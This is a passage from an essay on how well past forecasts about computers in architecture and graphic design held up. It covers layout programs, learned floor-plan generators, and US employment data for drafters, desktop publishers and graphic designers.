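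*Humans vs. Computer Algorithms for the Plant Layout Problem*, a 1980 experiment, found that CRAFT, a widely used layout program, did as well as people at minimising walking. It did better than them as the number of departments grew, provided that the people had not seen the computer's results. A forecast that programs would gain this ability, and nothing more, would have been right by 1980.

Cross concluded in his 1977 book, *The Automated Architect*, that computer-aided design would be of very limited use to designers and could do profound harm to their work and jobs. "I have seen the future; and it doesn't work!" he told readers of the *RIBA Journal*.

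Cross set no date for his forecast that the software would be of very limited use, but offices adopted the software during the 1980s and 1990s, so he was wrong. His forecast was too broad because he had tested programs that chose where rooms should go, while most offices bought software to draw what an architect had already decided.

By 2001 he accepted that computers in design practice had been inevitable. He still thought a computer that designed under human supervision would be more satisfying to work with than the CAD systems of the day. His later work on amateur posters had persuaded him that a machine could make some aesthetic judgments. But he now valued the question "Can a machine design?" mainly for what it could reveal about how people design.

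### Was walking distance the right thing to minimise?

Alexander used the hospital study as his example of a problem cut down to what a computer can handle. He admired its technical ingenuity but objected that it counted walking and left out more important things, such as patients' well-being, the speed of their recovery, and the conditions in which doctors diagnose best. Souder and Clark had already accepted part of this criticism. They divided a building's properties into utility, amenity and expression, and said they had dealt mainly with utility.

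Alexander also doubted that the computer helped even with traffic. He thought an intelligent designer could look at the plans and tell roughly how much walking each would cause, so the machine improved only the second decimal place of the estimate. The number of alternatives it could examine did not impress him either, because they were all much alike. A driver who needs a block of wood to stop a car from rolling does not compare a hundred blocks that differ by a millimetre. In the layout experiments, people did about as well as the programs on small problems, which supports his view, but the results on large problems support it less.

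At the time, Alexander had his own method for using a computer in design. In *Notes on the Synthesis of Form* (1964), he proposed listing every way a building could go wrong, which he called misfits, and marking which ones affected one another. A program would then divide the list into groups that were as independent as possible, and the architect would solve one group at a time.

In *Computer-Augmented Design* (1966), Bernholtz and Bierstone used computer programs to break down the problem of designing a medium-sized house in Canada, but the architects still had to design the house. They listed 72 misfits, or problems the design should avoid, such as a large area of snow to shovel and noise in the quiet rooms, and linked them by hand. The original program kept splitting the list in two, so it considered each misfit only within its own half, and no misfit could belong to two groups. Alexander's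 newer programs avoided these limits by forming all the groups in one step, but they lost the order in which the architect should combine the answers. Bernholtz and Bierstone restored the order by running the programs in turn.

In the preface to the 1971 paperback of the same book, Alexander rejected the study of design methods altogether. He thought it absurd to separate the study of designing from the practice of it.

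The sceptics' best-known term comes from *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), in which the design theorist Horst Rittel and the city planner Melvin Webber called the problems of social planning "wicked". A wicked problem has no definitive statement, because deciding what the problem is already favours some solutions. It also has no rule for when to stop, no complete list of possible solutions, and no final test of whether a solution was right. Each attempt changes the situation, so nobody can try again from the same starting point.

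"Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning" (1973) called social problems such as poverty and crime "wicked", meaning that they have no definitive formulation. Architects and design theorists soon applied the idea to buildings. If designing a building is a wicked problem, a layout program's formula is inadequate from the start, because the hard part is choosing what to minimise.

Flemming's *Get with the program* (1994) replied that critics of computer-aided architectural design often relied on fallacies. One was to treat design as an indivisible process and conclude that computers could not help with any part of it. Another was to insist that software support current practice and to reject any approach that challenged it.

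The record supports Flemming on the general point. Offices handed over parts of the work to computers, such as structural calculations, drawings and perspective views, without first agreeing on a theory of design. An engineer can check whether a beam is strong enough without reconsidering where the kitchen goes.

Room layout is much harder to separate from other design decisions, and the sceptics were right about it. Moving a room also changes its daylight, plumbing, noise, structure and cost. In the Canadian house, the misfit about shelter for cars was linked to eight others, including snow clearing, outside noise and the safety of children. A program that places rooms by walking distance alone settles all these matters without any data on them, and the architect then has to reconsider them.

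The layout programs also needed counts of the trips people make between rooms, which a hospital can collect but a family planning a house rarely has. For a small building, an architect working by eye could produce a plan roughly as good.

### Programs that learn from existing plans

Later software let the designer set several goals at once. Autodesk, the company behind AutoCAD, developed Dreamcatcher, a system for what it calls generative design. The designer enters goals and constraints, the software produces thousands of options that meet them, and the designer compares the trade-offs and picks one. *The Decline of Architects* (Kołata and Zierke, 2021) cites an office and research building in Toronto's MaRS Innovation District. The building's design started from the needs and wishes of its future users.

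Autodesk later added generative design to Revit, its building-modelling program, and bought a site-planning company whose product it relaunched as Forma in 2023. These tools address Alexander's complaint that one countable quantity crowds out other goals, but someone still has to turn each goal into something the software can measure.

Learned plan generators avoid some of that work by picking up patterns from large collections of plans. Many train on RPLAN, a set of about 80,000 plans of real apartments. Researchers judge them mainly by a score called Compatibility, which counts the changes needed to make a plan's room connections match those requested, so a perfect score is zero.

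In *Generative Floor Plan Design with LLMs via Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a language model receives a diagram of rooms and their sizes and writes a plan. Its eight-room plans averaged about 0.15 wrong connections each, compared with 2.5 for an earlier generator. Rooms occasionally overlapped in the larger plans.

A floor plan can connect every room correctly and still contain a room too narrow to use. Shao (2026), in *Where Generated Floor Plans Stop*, tested for this with checks adapted from a layout program that professionals use. One check divides a room's short side by its long side and compares the result with a minimum for that type of room. Shao set the minimums so that the check rejected 5 per cent of the real apartments in the RPLAN dataset. It rejected 33.7 per cent of the plans from House-GAN++, a generator published in 2021. A plan's Compatibility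 score, which measures how well the connections between its rooms match those requested, barely predicted whether it would pass.

The result can't be extended to every generator, because most of the plans from two newer ones, HouseDiffusion and GSDiff, got no verdict. HouseDiffusion's plans mainly stopped at the start because their rooms did not fit together to fill the outline. GSDiff's mainly stopped at a later check, which requires walls to meet at right angles. Shao leaves open whether the generators or the way they represent a plan caused these stops. A rejected room may also be livable, and one was a real Swiss kitchen 1.3 metres wide and 4.57 metres long.

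Autodesk's researchers have since used architects' judgment to train models. In *FLOORA*, Rezaei-Shoshtari, Wozniczka and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to divide a floor of an apartment building into homes, corridors and cores (the shafts that hold stairs and lifts). They began with 4.1 million synthetic layouts, but the resulting plans often had poor circulation and badly placed cores. Practising architects then rated and ranked the model's plans, four at a time, and corrected the best of each four. This produced 10,000 corrected layouts and 90,000 comparisons between pairs of plans.

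From the comparisons the researchers trained a second model to give each layout a score *r*. The probability that an architect prefers layout 1 to layout 2 is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))

so a layout that scores one point higher should win about 73 per cent of the time. In the last stage of training, the plan generator earned a reward that combined this score with fixed rules. The rules covered matters such as whether spaces overlapped, whether they filled the floor, and whether enough homes met a minimum size.

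The 1960s formula contained only what a researcher could count, but this one also contains preferences that the architects never had to put into words. That greatly weakens Alexander's claim that a computer can deal only with what people can encode. People chose a FLOORA model's layout as the best in 89.3 per cent of evaluations. Its rivals were other AI models, including much larger general-purpose ones, so the figure does not show how it compares with an architect. The model was also given the outline of the building, and deciding the outline is much of an architect's work.

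### What architects use AI for

The Royal Institute of British Architects (RIBA) has surveyed its members about AI three times. The share of practices using it at least occasionally rose from 41 per cent in 2024 to 59 per cent in 2025 and 74 per cent in 2026 (Croft and Benz, *RIBA AI Report 2026 charts the growing role of artificial intelligence*, 2026). *AI adoption reaches tipping point across UK architecture* (2026), an announcement from Britain's Construction Industry Council (CIC), says the same practices use AI "for most projects", which is too strong. In the 2025 survey, only 14 per cent used it on most or all of their projects (RIBA, 2025).

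Among practices that use AI, 56 per cent use it for early-stage visualisation, 40 per cent to check designs against standards and regulations, 32 per cent for managing the practice, and 24 per cent for specifications or technical design. Laying out plans is not listed as a use, though the figures for visualisation and technical design may include some of it.

Among the respondents who use AI, 73 per cent report higher productivity, but only 17 per cent say their designs are better. The architects Cross studied reported much the same in 1967, when a team of people in the next room played the part of the computer.

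Architects expect more change than they have seen. In earlier RIBA research, half of respondents predicted that technology would have a "transformational effect" on concept design. In 2026, 59 per cent of practices expected AI to reduce staff across the profession, but CIC reports no clear evidence of sector-wide cuts yet.

Fifty-five per cent also think that AI will let people without sufficient qualifications design buildings. Sanford Greenfield, the architect who organised the Boston conference, had asked in his foreword to its proceedings whether outsiders who understood computers but not architectural form might one day produce competent buildings.

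The 2026 survey came out in July, and the models have improved since. The architect Stephen Gallagher gave thirteen of them his rough sketches of a simple house, with an old set of construction drawings as a reference. He reports in *AI Can Draw Blueprints Now* (2026) that every model released before September made significant errors in the basic floor plan. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released that month, used no CAD software and produced a set of drawings that he judged good enough for a building permit.

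Gallagher gave it written comments and marked up two drafts in red, as a senior architect does for a junior. Cross had proposed a similar arrangement in 1967, in which the computer would draw and the designer would ask for changes. This came soon after 2021, when Kołata and Zierke described computers as nowhere near able to replace architects and predicted that they would not do so in the coming decades.

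The deadline for that prediction is still many years away, and Gallagher's test does not refute it. He designed the house himself, and his sketches contained enough information for an experienced drafter to finish the job. The model had to turn his sketches into drawings and correct its mistakes when he pointed them out, which is work that architects have traditionally given to drafters.

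## Did drawing software eliminate drafters and deskill designers?

Drafters turn the sketches of architects and engineers into technical drawings, the first task that CAD took over. If software eliminates the people whose main task it performs, drafters should be affected sooner than architects or engineers, for whom drawing was one task among many. Forecasters in the 1980s expected CAD to stop drafting employment from growing. Critics of CAD expected it to make skilled design work routine, even where the jobs survived.

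### The projections of 1983 and 1985

In *Occupational employment projections through 1995*, published by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics in November 1983, Silvestri, Lukasiewicz and Einstein projected that the number of drafters would rise from 302,000 in 1982 to 318,000 in 1995. That is 5 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for all occupations, 40 per cent for architects and 49 per cent for engineers. They wrote that CAD would "severely limit the employment growth of drafters". Even the 5 per cent was partly recovery from a recession, since there had been 307,000 drafters in 1979.

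This forecast is easier to score than most because it has a number and a date, and the same agency went on counting. The Bureau's analysts estimated what share of each industry's workers would be drafters, multiplied it by the industry's projected workforce, and added up the results:

*E* = Σ *s* × *N*

Here *s* is drafters' share of the industry's workers and *N* is the total number of workers. Suppose 2 per cent of an industry's 1,000,000 workers are drafters. If CAD cuts that share to 1.7 per cent while the industry's workforce grows by a fifth, the number of drafters rises from 20,000 to 20,400. A forecast can therefore be right about the software's effect on the share but wrong about the number of jobs, or the reverse.

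The analysts changed the shares by judgment. For the 1984–95 projections, their guidelines defined a "significant" change as 10 to 20 per cent. GAO's *Specific Technological Assumptions Affecting The Bureau Of Labor Statistics' 1995 Employment Projections* (1985) examined the 1983 round, including the 40 occupations the Bureau expected to add the most jobs. The analysts usually assumed new technologies would develop and spread gradually. GAO concluded that nobody could isolate the effect of any single assumption on the final figures. Drafters were not among the 40, but the Bureau used the same process for them, so probably nobody could say how many drafting jobs it expected CAD to remove.

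Two years later the Bureau was more hopeful. In *Occupational employment projections*, Silvestri and Lukasiewicz (1985) projected that the number of drafters would rise 11 per cent, from 345,000 in 1984 to 384,000 in 1995. They still expected CAD to make drafting more efficient, but argued that firms would need more drafting and would use CAD to improve its quality, and that this would prevent a decline. Their projection depended on growing demand, as in the elasticity example, where the office takes on staff because cheaper drawings bring in more orders.

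The economy was recovering, but hiring may not explain all of the increase from 302,000 to 345,000 in two years. The Bureau had also cut its list of occupations from about 1,700 to a little over 500.

### The outcome in 1995

The Bureau later made its figures for 1984 and 1995 comparable. On that basis, demand did not prevent the number of drafters from falling 3.5 per cent, from 326,000 in 1984 to 315,000 in 1995. The 1985 projection, adjusted in the same way, was 367,000, or 17 per cent too high.

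The 1983 projection of 318,000 was within 1 per cent of the outcome, partly by luck, because the Bureau changed its definitions in between. But the 1983 team also described drafters' growth as "virtually nil", which was closer to what happened than the revision was.

The Bureau recalculated the projection twice to find the source of its error. With the actual size of each industry and the projected shares of drafters, the result was off by 3.4 per cent. With the actual shares and the projected industry sizes, it was off by 10.9 per cent. The analysts had therefore predicted fairly well the combined effect of CAD and everything else that alters the mix of workers within an industry. They made a larger error in projecting the size of the industries that employed drafters. They had expected manufacturing employment to grow, but it shrank as defence spending fell, imports rose and firms contracted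 out more of their work.

The figures for engineers support the same conclusion. In 1985 the Bureau expected engineering employment to grow rapidly and did not expect CAD to slow that growth.

| Occupation | 1984 | Projected for 1995 | Actual 1995 | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafters | 326,000 | 367,000 | 315,000 | −3.5% |
| Civil engineers | 188,000 | 243,000 | 188,000 | 0% |
| Mechanical engineers | 231,000 | 309,000 | 233,000 | +1% |
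| Industrial engineers | 117,000 | 152,000 | 116,000 | 0% |
| Electrical and electronics engineers | 399,000 | 607,000 | 353,000 | −11% |
| Designers | 198,000 | 252,000 | 307,000 | +55% |
| Typists and word processors | 922,000 | 954,000 | 662,000 | −28% |

Drafters did only slightly worse than civil, mechanical and industrial engineers, and better than electrical engineers, though some electrical engineers may have moved into computer occupations that the Bureau counted separately. Twelve years after cheap drawing software went on sale, it had done drafters little visible harm relative to the engineers they drew for.

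Typists fared much worse than drafters over the decade. The Bureau had expected word processors to slow the growth of typing jobs, but the number of jobs fell by more than a quarter. It had assumed that a very large number of workplaces already had the equipment, so it did not expect the decline in typists' share of the workforce to speed up. Almost all of the error came from its projections of that share, and hardly any from its projections of industry size. Office software could therefore sharply shrink an occupation within a decade, but CAD had not done this to drafting by 1995.

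The forecast for designers erred in the opposite direction. Their numbers grew twice as fast as the Bureau had projected, in a category that excludes architects, engineers and commercial artists. Anyone who extended the pessimism about drafters to design work in general would have been badly wrong.

These errors were typical of the Bureau. Rosenthal (1999), in *The quality of BLS projections*, found that the Bureau had projected broad trends in occupational employment fairly accurately but had not become more accurate over the decades.

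### Drafters after 1995

The larger fall came later. The Bureau's 2004 handbook entry, *Drafters*, reported that most drafters by then used CAD.

| Year | Drafters in the US | Change since the previous row, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 326,000 | |
| 1995 | 315,000 | −0.3% |
| 2006 | 253,000 | −2.0% |
| 2012 | 199,800 | −3.9% |
| 2019 | 200,900 | +0.1% |
| 2025 | 180,200 | −1.8% |

Athens Technical College's *Drafting Technology*, a course page that quotes the Bureau of Labor Statistics, gives the count for 2012, and a later version of the page gives the count for 2019. The latest count comes from the Bureau's *Drafters*, updated in August 2026. The Bureau revised its classifications several times over these forty years, so small changes between rows mean little, but no revision is likely to account for a fall of 45 per cent.

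Total US employment grew by 57 per cent between 1984 and 2023. If the number of drafters had grown at the same rate, there would have been about 510,000 of them in 2023. The actual number was close to a third of that.

The steepest drop, between 2006 and 2012, coincided with the collapse of American house building and the recession that followed. Architects are a useful comparison, since many drafters work in the same firms. The Bureau counted about 132,000 architects in 2006 and about 107,000 in 2012, a fall of 19 per cent, while the number of drafters fell by 21 per cent. By 2019 there were about 130,000 architects again, but the number of drafters had barely moved. The recession probably explains most of the timing, but not why drafter numbers didn't recover when architect numbers did. Firms seem to have let drafters go when work declined and managed without them when it returned.

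Some of the work also went abroad. CAD helped cause this, because drawings stored as files are easy to send to offices in countries with lower wages. The counts don't separate jobs lost this way from jobs that software removed directly.

Since 2020, employment trends have differed by drafting specialty. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 53,600 mechanical drafters and 24,000 electrical and electronics drafters in 2020. By 2025, each group had shrunk by about a fifth, to 42,100 and 18,900. The number of architectural and civil drafters, who draw buildings, roads and bridges, rose from 99,900 to 104,100 over the same period. The Bureau notes in its latest entry that firms rely on these drafters more heavily in the early stages of design.

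The Bureau continued to overestimate drafter employment. The 2008 edition of *Drafters* expected employment to grow more slowly than average, but by 2012 it had fallen by a fifth. A later projection, reprinted in *Employment Outlook for Drafters*, was for growth of 7 per cent between 2016 and 2026. In 2020 the Bureau expected employment to fall by 2 per cent by 2030, but by 2025 it had already fallen by 6 per cent. The Bureau now projects a rise of 1 per cent by 2035, because it expects growth in architectural and civil drafting to outweigh losses in every other kind.

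### Where the drawing went

Firms still needed drawings, but according to the Bureau, CAD and building information modelling make each drafter more productive and let engineers and architects do many tasks that drafters used to do.

Drawing software can reduce the need for drafters in two ways. It can let one drafter do the work of two at drawing boards. It can also let the engineer who models a part on the screen produce most of the drawing as a by-product, so that nobody needs to redraw it. The drawing console that Coons described to architects in 1964 implied the second.

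Drafters' share of the architecture and engineering workforce has roughly halved since 1984. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures for that year, they made up about 14 per cent of all architects, surveyors, engineers, engineering technicians and drafters in the country. The Bureau projects that architecture and engineering occupations, a group with a similar membership, will add 139,900 jobs, or 5.3 per cent, from 2024 to 2034. That implies about 2.6 million workers in 2024, of whom drafters were about 7 per cent.

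### Did designers lose their skills?

Harry Braverman, an American writer and former metalworker, stated the deskilling forecast in its general form in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He argued that employers use machinery to separate planning work from doing it, so that a few specialists plan and everyone else carries out small steps that need little training and pay little.

Mike Cooley, an engineer and trade unionist at the British aircraft parts maker Lucas Aerospace, applied this to design. In *Architect or Bee?* (1980), he warned that CAD would do to the design office what automated machine tools had done to the workshop. He expected employers to run expensive computers around the clock and put designers on shifts to serve them. The computer would set the pace, and the designer's judgment would count for less.

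Neither man gave a date or a measure for the forecast, so anyone scoring it has to choose their own. Shift work, training, pay and the division of labour are all relevant.

The fear about shift work made sense for the equipment of the 1970s. Running the $150,000 workstation for two shifts a day would have halved its hourly cost and lowered the speed-up needed to break even from 4.8 times to 2.9. For the 1988 system, a second shift would have lowered it only from 1.2 to 1.1, hardly enough to justify night work. Cooley's argument depended on the high price of the equipment, which fell sharply within a few years of his book.

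Training requirements have not fallen as the forecast implies. In both 2004 and 2008 the Bureau advised that job prospects were best for people with at least two years of training after high school and considerable skill with CAD. In 2026 it still lists an associate's degree, normally a two-year college course, as the typical qualification for new drafters. Drafters also have to add details to architectural plans using their own knowledge of how buildings are constructed, which software that draws straight lines does not supply.

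In May 2025 the median drafter earned $68,090 a year, a third more than the median for all workers. In the wider group that includes engineering and mapping technicians, the gap narrowed from 40 per cent in 2020 to 35 per cent in 2025. This may be a slight sign of erosion, but it could equally reflect faster raises for low-paid workers elsewhere.

These figures cover only the drafters who kept their jobs, not those who had spent years learning to draw by hand and left when drawing boards went out of use. Those drafters' skill did lose its value, and Cooley was right to worry about that.

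In design offices, CAD brought planning and execution closer together, since the engineer who decides what a part will be like now often draws it too. Braverman had forecast the opposite, that the division of labour would separate them further. Harold Salzman argued in a 1989 article on the limits of automating design and drafting that the software still needed people with design knowledge to operate it. Drafting shrank as an occupation, and the people who did the planning took over much of its work.

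It is less clear whether this made engineers' and architects' own work better or worse. Drawing takes time they could spend on design, but it also gives them direct control over details they once had to explain to someone else. The landscape architects in Tai's survey reported better drawings but little gain in creativity, which falls short of the degradation Cooley described.

### How far the forecasts were out

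| Forecast | Due | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau, 1983: drafters grow 5 per cent, to 318,000 | 1995 | 315,000, on revised definitions | Very small |
| Bureau, 1985: drafters grow 11 per cent because demand prevents a decline | 1995 | Fell 3.5 per cent | Mechanism: the industries that employed them grew less than expected |
| Bureau, 1985: designers grow by about a quarter | 1995 | Grew 55 per cent | Scope: about half the actual growth |
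| Bureau, for 2016–26: drafters grow 7 per cent | 2026 | About 200,000 in 2018, 180,200 in 2025 | Wrong direction, barring a large rise in the last year |
| Bureau, for 2020–30: drafters fall 2 per cent | 2030 | Down 6 per cent by 2025 | Too small so far |
| Braverman and Cooley, 1974 and 1980: machinery strips skill from design work | None | Drafters fewer but still trained; engineers draw more | Mechanism; timing cannot be scored |

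CAD greatly reduced the number of drafters, but slowly. In 1995, when affordable systems had been on sale for more than a decade, nearly all the jobs were still there. Over the next thirty years the occupation lost 43 per cent of them, or about 1.9 per cent a year. At that pace, retirements and ordinary job changes can absorb much of the decline. People still enter the trade, and the Bureau expects about 14,400 openings a year, mostly to replace people who leave.

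The Bureau's economists now treat slow displacement as the normal case. Machovec, Rieley and Rolen (2025) write in *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* that displacement "tends to take longer than technologists typically expect", and their method assumes that technology will keep changing at its past pace. Drafters fit this pattern, but photographic process workers, who developed film and made prints, do not. The Bureau anticipated the shift to digital cameras and projected that the occupation would shrink by 23.6 per cent between 2004 and 2014, but it shrank by two-thirds. Customers no longer needed film developed, whereas builders and manufacturers still needed drawings and people to make them on screen.

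That last condition now holds less firmly. The model in Gallagher's test produced the drawings itself, and an architect who can get permit drawings that way needs a drafter less than one who only has CAD. The forty-year decline happened while the software needed an operator, so it is a weak guide to how fast jobs will disappear when the software doesn't need one.

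## Did software replace graphic designers?

Graphic designers decide how words and pictures will look together on a page, a package or a screen. Until the mid-1980s, designers usually sent their layouts to a typesetter, who set the words in type. Prepress workers then turned the pages into printing plates. Typesetters put designers' decisions into exact form, much like drafters did for engineers.

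In his *Introduction* to an issue of *Design Quarterly* (Seitz, 1966), the graphic designer Peter Seitz noted that print shops were rapidly buying computer-controlled typesetters. He expected computerised typesetting, computer-generated images and new printing methods to have their most direct effect on "the graphic designer, layout artist and typographer". He gave no date and did not say who would gain or lose.

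### Typesetters and desktop publishers

In 1985 Apple's laser printer and the page-layout program PageMaker let an office produce pages that looked typeset, and people began to call this desktop publishing. The user moved columns of text and pictures around a screen that showed the page roughly as it would print. Laying out the page now also set the type, so typesetting was no longer a separate step. CAD likewise removed drafting as a separate step wherever engineers began to model parts themselves.

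The economist James Bessen wrote one of the early desktop publishing programs. According to BU Law's *Automation Doesn’t Mean Automatic Unemployment* (2020), demand for traditional typesetting then dropped dramatically while the need for graphic designers grew. In a 2015 article for the IMF, Bessen used the case to show how one occupation can gain jobs as a related one loses them.

Computers had been replacing typesetters' equipment since the 1960s, so desktop publishing finished a change already under way. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) no longer counts typesetters as a separate occupation. The fiftieth volume of *Visible Language*, a design journal, lists what had changed since the journal's founding, beginning with "typesetters – gone".

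For a while the software seemed to have created a replacement occupation. *Printing*, a Bureau guide to the industry, reported that computers had eliminated many prepress jobs but opened new ones for digital typesetters and desktop publishers, who lay out pages on a screen. BLS (2001) projected that desktop publishing would be the country's sixth-fastest-growing occupation, with employment rising 67 per cent, from 38,000 in 2000 to 63,000 in 2010.

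By 2010 there were only 20,100 desktop publishers, according to ACT's *Desktop Publisher*, a careers page. The two counts may not cover the same workers, but that is unlikely to explain a forecast three times too high. A later edition of the Bureau's *Desktop Publishers* instead projected a 15 per cent decline between 2010 and 2020. That was also far too mild, since the number had fallen by 75 per cent by 2024.

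The table compares desktop publishers with graphic designers. The 2000 figure for graphic designers comes from the Bureau's handbook of that period, and the 2024 figures come from Adobe's *The economic state of creative professions* (2026), which compiles the Bureau's data.

| Occupation | 2000 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic designers | 190,000 | 265,900 | +40% |
| Desktop publishers | 38,000 | 5,000 | −87% |
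| Both | 228,000 | 270,900 | +19% |

Total US employment grew by about 17 per cent between 2000 and 2025, so combined employment of graphic designers and desktop publishers roughly kept pace with the workforce. Layout work moved from desktop publishers to graphic designers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says in the 2026 edition of *Desktop Publishers* that graphic designers, web designers and editors increasingly do this work themselves. It counts 4,600 desktop publishers in 2025 and expects 4,000 by 2035.

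In 2001 the Bureau correctly predicted that use of the software would spread, but it wrongly assumed that more use would require more specialists to operate it. Instead, the programs became ordinary office tools. The number of desktop publishers fell by about 8 per cent a year between 2000 and 2025, more than four times the rate for drafters after 1995. Drafters contribute knowledge of how buildings or machines go together, whereas desktop publishers typically need about a month of on-the-job training.

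### Rules for posters that are "not bad"

Desktop publishing also let people with no training lay out notices and newsletters, often badly. In the mid-1990s Cross, with G. Glaze and J. Johnson, tried to write down what was wrong with these layouts. They doubted that anyone could state rules for good graphic design, but thought it might be possible to state rules for bad design. Software could then point out the faults, so that an amateur's poster would at least be "not bad".

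The researchers collected A4 posters from the noticeboards of their own departments and asked two expert graphic designers to criticise them. They turned the criticisms into rules, then followed each rule literally, as a computer would, until no ambiguity remained. Finally, they applied the rules to a new set of posters and compared the results with the experts' comments.

Fewer than twenty rules, published in 1996, were enough to remove the common layout faults. One required the left and right margins to be equal. Another required all the text to be centred if more than 70 per cent of it already was, so on a poster with eight of ten lines centred, a program would centre the other two. Neither rule helps to decide whether centred text suits the event, or which words a passer-by should see first.

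The experts did not always follow their own rules. When the researchers pointed this out, the experts happily agreed that the rules were valid but said they didn't have to apply in every case. Two experts and some departmental posters are thin evidence, and Cross described the work only as a demonstration in principle. Still, it suggests why competent layout is easier to automate than good layout. A program can check that margins match, but when a designer breaks that rule on purpose, the page doesn't show the reason.

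### Websites that were supposed to design themselves

In October 2014 a San Francisco company called The Grid began selling subscriptions to a service that would use artificial intelligence to design websites. In its promotional video, the company asked, "Wouldn't it be better if websites just made themselves?" Customers would supply the content and choose a colour palette, a font and a layout style, and the software would do the rest. According to The Next Web (2015), the software relied on constraint solvers, which look for an arrangement that meets given conditions, as Sketchpad had done with lines and points.

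More than 61,000 people paid in advance for The Grid. Pagecloud's *What happened to the Grid* describes what they received. Pagecloud sells a competing website builder and offered The Grid's customers a free year, so its explanations of the failure call for some caution. Most of its dates, however, come from public posts and news reports.

| The Grid's promise | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Spring 2015 | First 100 customers admitted in June 2015; public release in September 2016 |
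| All customers online | Before January 2016 | About a quarter had access by mid-January; the rest by August |
| Third version of the software | 17 November 2017 | Still missing in March 2019, when the company had taken down all customers' sites |

The Grid's software did produce websites, and the company claimed over 200,000 of them, according to VKTR's post-release review, *The Grid AI Powered Website Builder Doesn't Check Enough Boxes*. A customer who disliked the result could change the original style choices or reject the design, and the software would generate another one, but the customer could not move a heading or match a firm's existing colours. Pagecloud likened this to roulette. Cross had proposed in 1967 that a computer should do the drawing while the designer asked for amendments, and The Grid provided only the drawing.

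Templates succeeded where The Grid failed. A person designs a template once, and thousands of customers fill it with their own words and pictures. If a template takes 40 hours to design and 1,000 customers use it, each site takes 2.4 minutes of a designer's time. Customers see the design before choosing it and can edit it afterwards. Canva, launched in 2013, offered templates for posters, invitations and social-media pictures, and had more than 200 million monthly users by late 2024. Wix, a website builder, added an AI tool in 2016 that worked from templates.

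Templates must have taken some work from professionals, since many of the people who used them would otherwise have hired someone or gone without. But they did not stop people earning a living from web design. In May 2025 the median web and digital interface designer earned $104,000, which Adobe puts at 17.8 per cent more than in 2015 after inflation. The 2015 figure is approximate because the Bureau of Labor Statistics then grouped these designers with web developers. Businesses that had once wanted a page with their address and opening hours now wanted online shops, booking systems and phone apps, which templates could only partly provide.

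The Grid's forecast looks more plausible in 2026, because coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code can build a working website from a description and then change the parts the customer objects to. The Grid was about a decade early, and a different method eventually worked.

### Girling's designer of 2025

In *AI and the future of design* (Girling, 2017), published in January 2017, Rob Girling, co-founder of the design firm Artefact, predicted that designers would become curators by 2025. They would set goals and limits, then choose from and refine hundreds of variations generated by software. Amateurs would produce acceptable work more easily, which might push down professional prices, though star designers would probably be unaffected.

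Girling cited desktop publishing as a precedent. He said it had eliminated the lower end of the market and increased demand for the very best designers. He added that these top designers would dominate only until AI could surprise people with completely new ideas.

The tools he had in mind were Autodesk's Dreamcatcher and the rules that generated the planets in the video game *No Man's Sky*. Image generators, which turn a written description into a picture, arrived instead. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022, and Midjourney and Stable Diffusion followed that summer. These programs learned from vast numbers of existing pictures, so nobody had to write the design rules first.

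| Girling's claim | Outcome by 2025 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Software generates many variations and the designer selects | Available to any designer from 2022 | None on capability; mechanism, since the programs learned from pictures |
| Amateurs do acceptable work, with possible pressure on prices | Demand for freelance image work fell from 2022; salaried pay stood still after inflation | None |
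| Star designers remain unaffected | Depends on who counts as a star | Cannot be scored |
| Virtual and augmented reality become the next frontier for designers | Headsets remained a niche product | Scope |
| More people outside the profession learn to work like designers | Many make designs, mostly with software and without the training he expected | Mechanism |

This is a good record for an eight-year forecast, and better than Coons's or Minsky's over five or six years. Girling also argued that design was safe in the short term, and it was, since the number of graphic designers hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. But he did not forecast how many designers there would be in 2025, which is what a student choosing a degree would most want to know.

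### What freelancers lost

The clearest early evidence about image generators comes from websites where customers post small jobs and freelancers bid for them. In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu analysed about 1.4 million job posts on one large platform between July 2021 and July 2023. After image generators appeared, posts for image creation fell by about 17 per cent relative to posts for work that depended more on manual skills.

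Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou followed individual freelancers on the platform Upwork. After the release of DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, the monthly number of jobs won by people who offered design, image editing and art fell by about 4 per cent relative to freelancers in work less exposed to AI, and their earnings fell by about 9 per cent.

The two results measure different things. When a customer makes a picture with Midjourney instead of hiring someone, the platform loses a job post. Some freelancers then leave, and those who stay share the remaining jobs, so each of them loses proportionally less work than the market does. Both studies also assume that the two groups they compare would have followed the same trend without AI. That is plausible but not certain, because demand for online services was also changing for other reasons after the pandemic.

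There is little support for Girling's idea that the best designers would escape, although by stars Girling did not mean people who succeed on Upwork. Hui and colleagues found that a strong record of past work did not protect freelancers after ChatGPT's release, and the top ones may have lost more. Their main analysis covered writing and other text work.

Small commissions were easy to automate because a customer who wants one illustration can describe it in a sentence, judge the result at a glance and try again for almost nothing. Whole commissioned projects are much harder, and AI agents did poorly on them in the first tests in 2025. Cheaper pictures surely led people to use more of them, but the programs made the extra ones. In the elasticity example, the office gained orders when drawings became cheaper because customers still had to buy them there.

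### What happened to salaried designers

Employment of salaried graphic designers held up for longer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) surveys employers each year, so its counts leave out the self-employed. BLS published the 2023 count, Adobe reports the later counts and the 2025 pay, and Nossi College of Art & Design's *Is Graphic Design Still a Good Career in 2026?* gives the 2024 pay.

| May | Graphic designers employed | Median annual pay |
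|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 212,720 | $58,910 |
| 2024 | 214,260 | $61,300 |
| 2025 | 197,830 | $62,960 |

Employment of graphic designers did not visibly fall in the first two years after image generators became widely available, but then it fell by 7.7 per cent in a year. Sampling error, which was 0.7 per cent in 2023, is far too small to account for that, though the fall could have several causes. About one graphic designer in eight worked in printing or in newspaper and book publishing in 2023, industries that had been shrinking long before AI. Some employers may also have moved people into web and interface design, which the Bureau counts separately.

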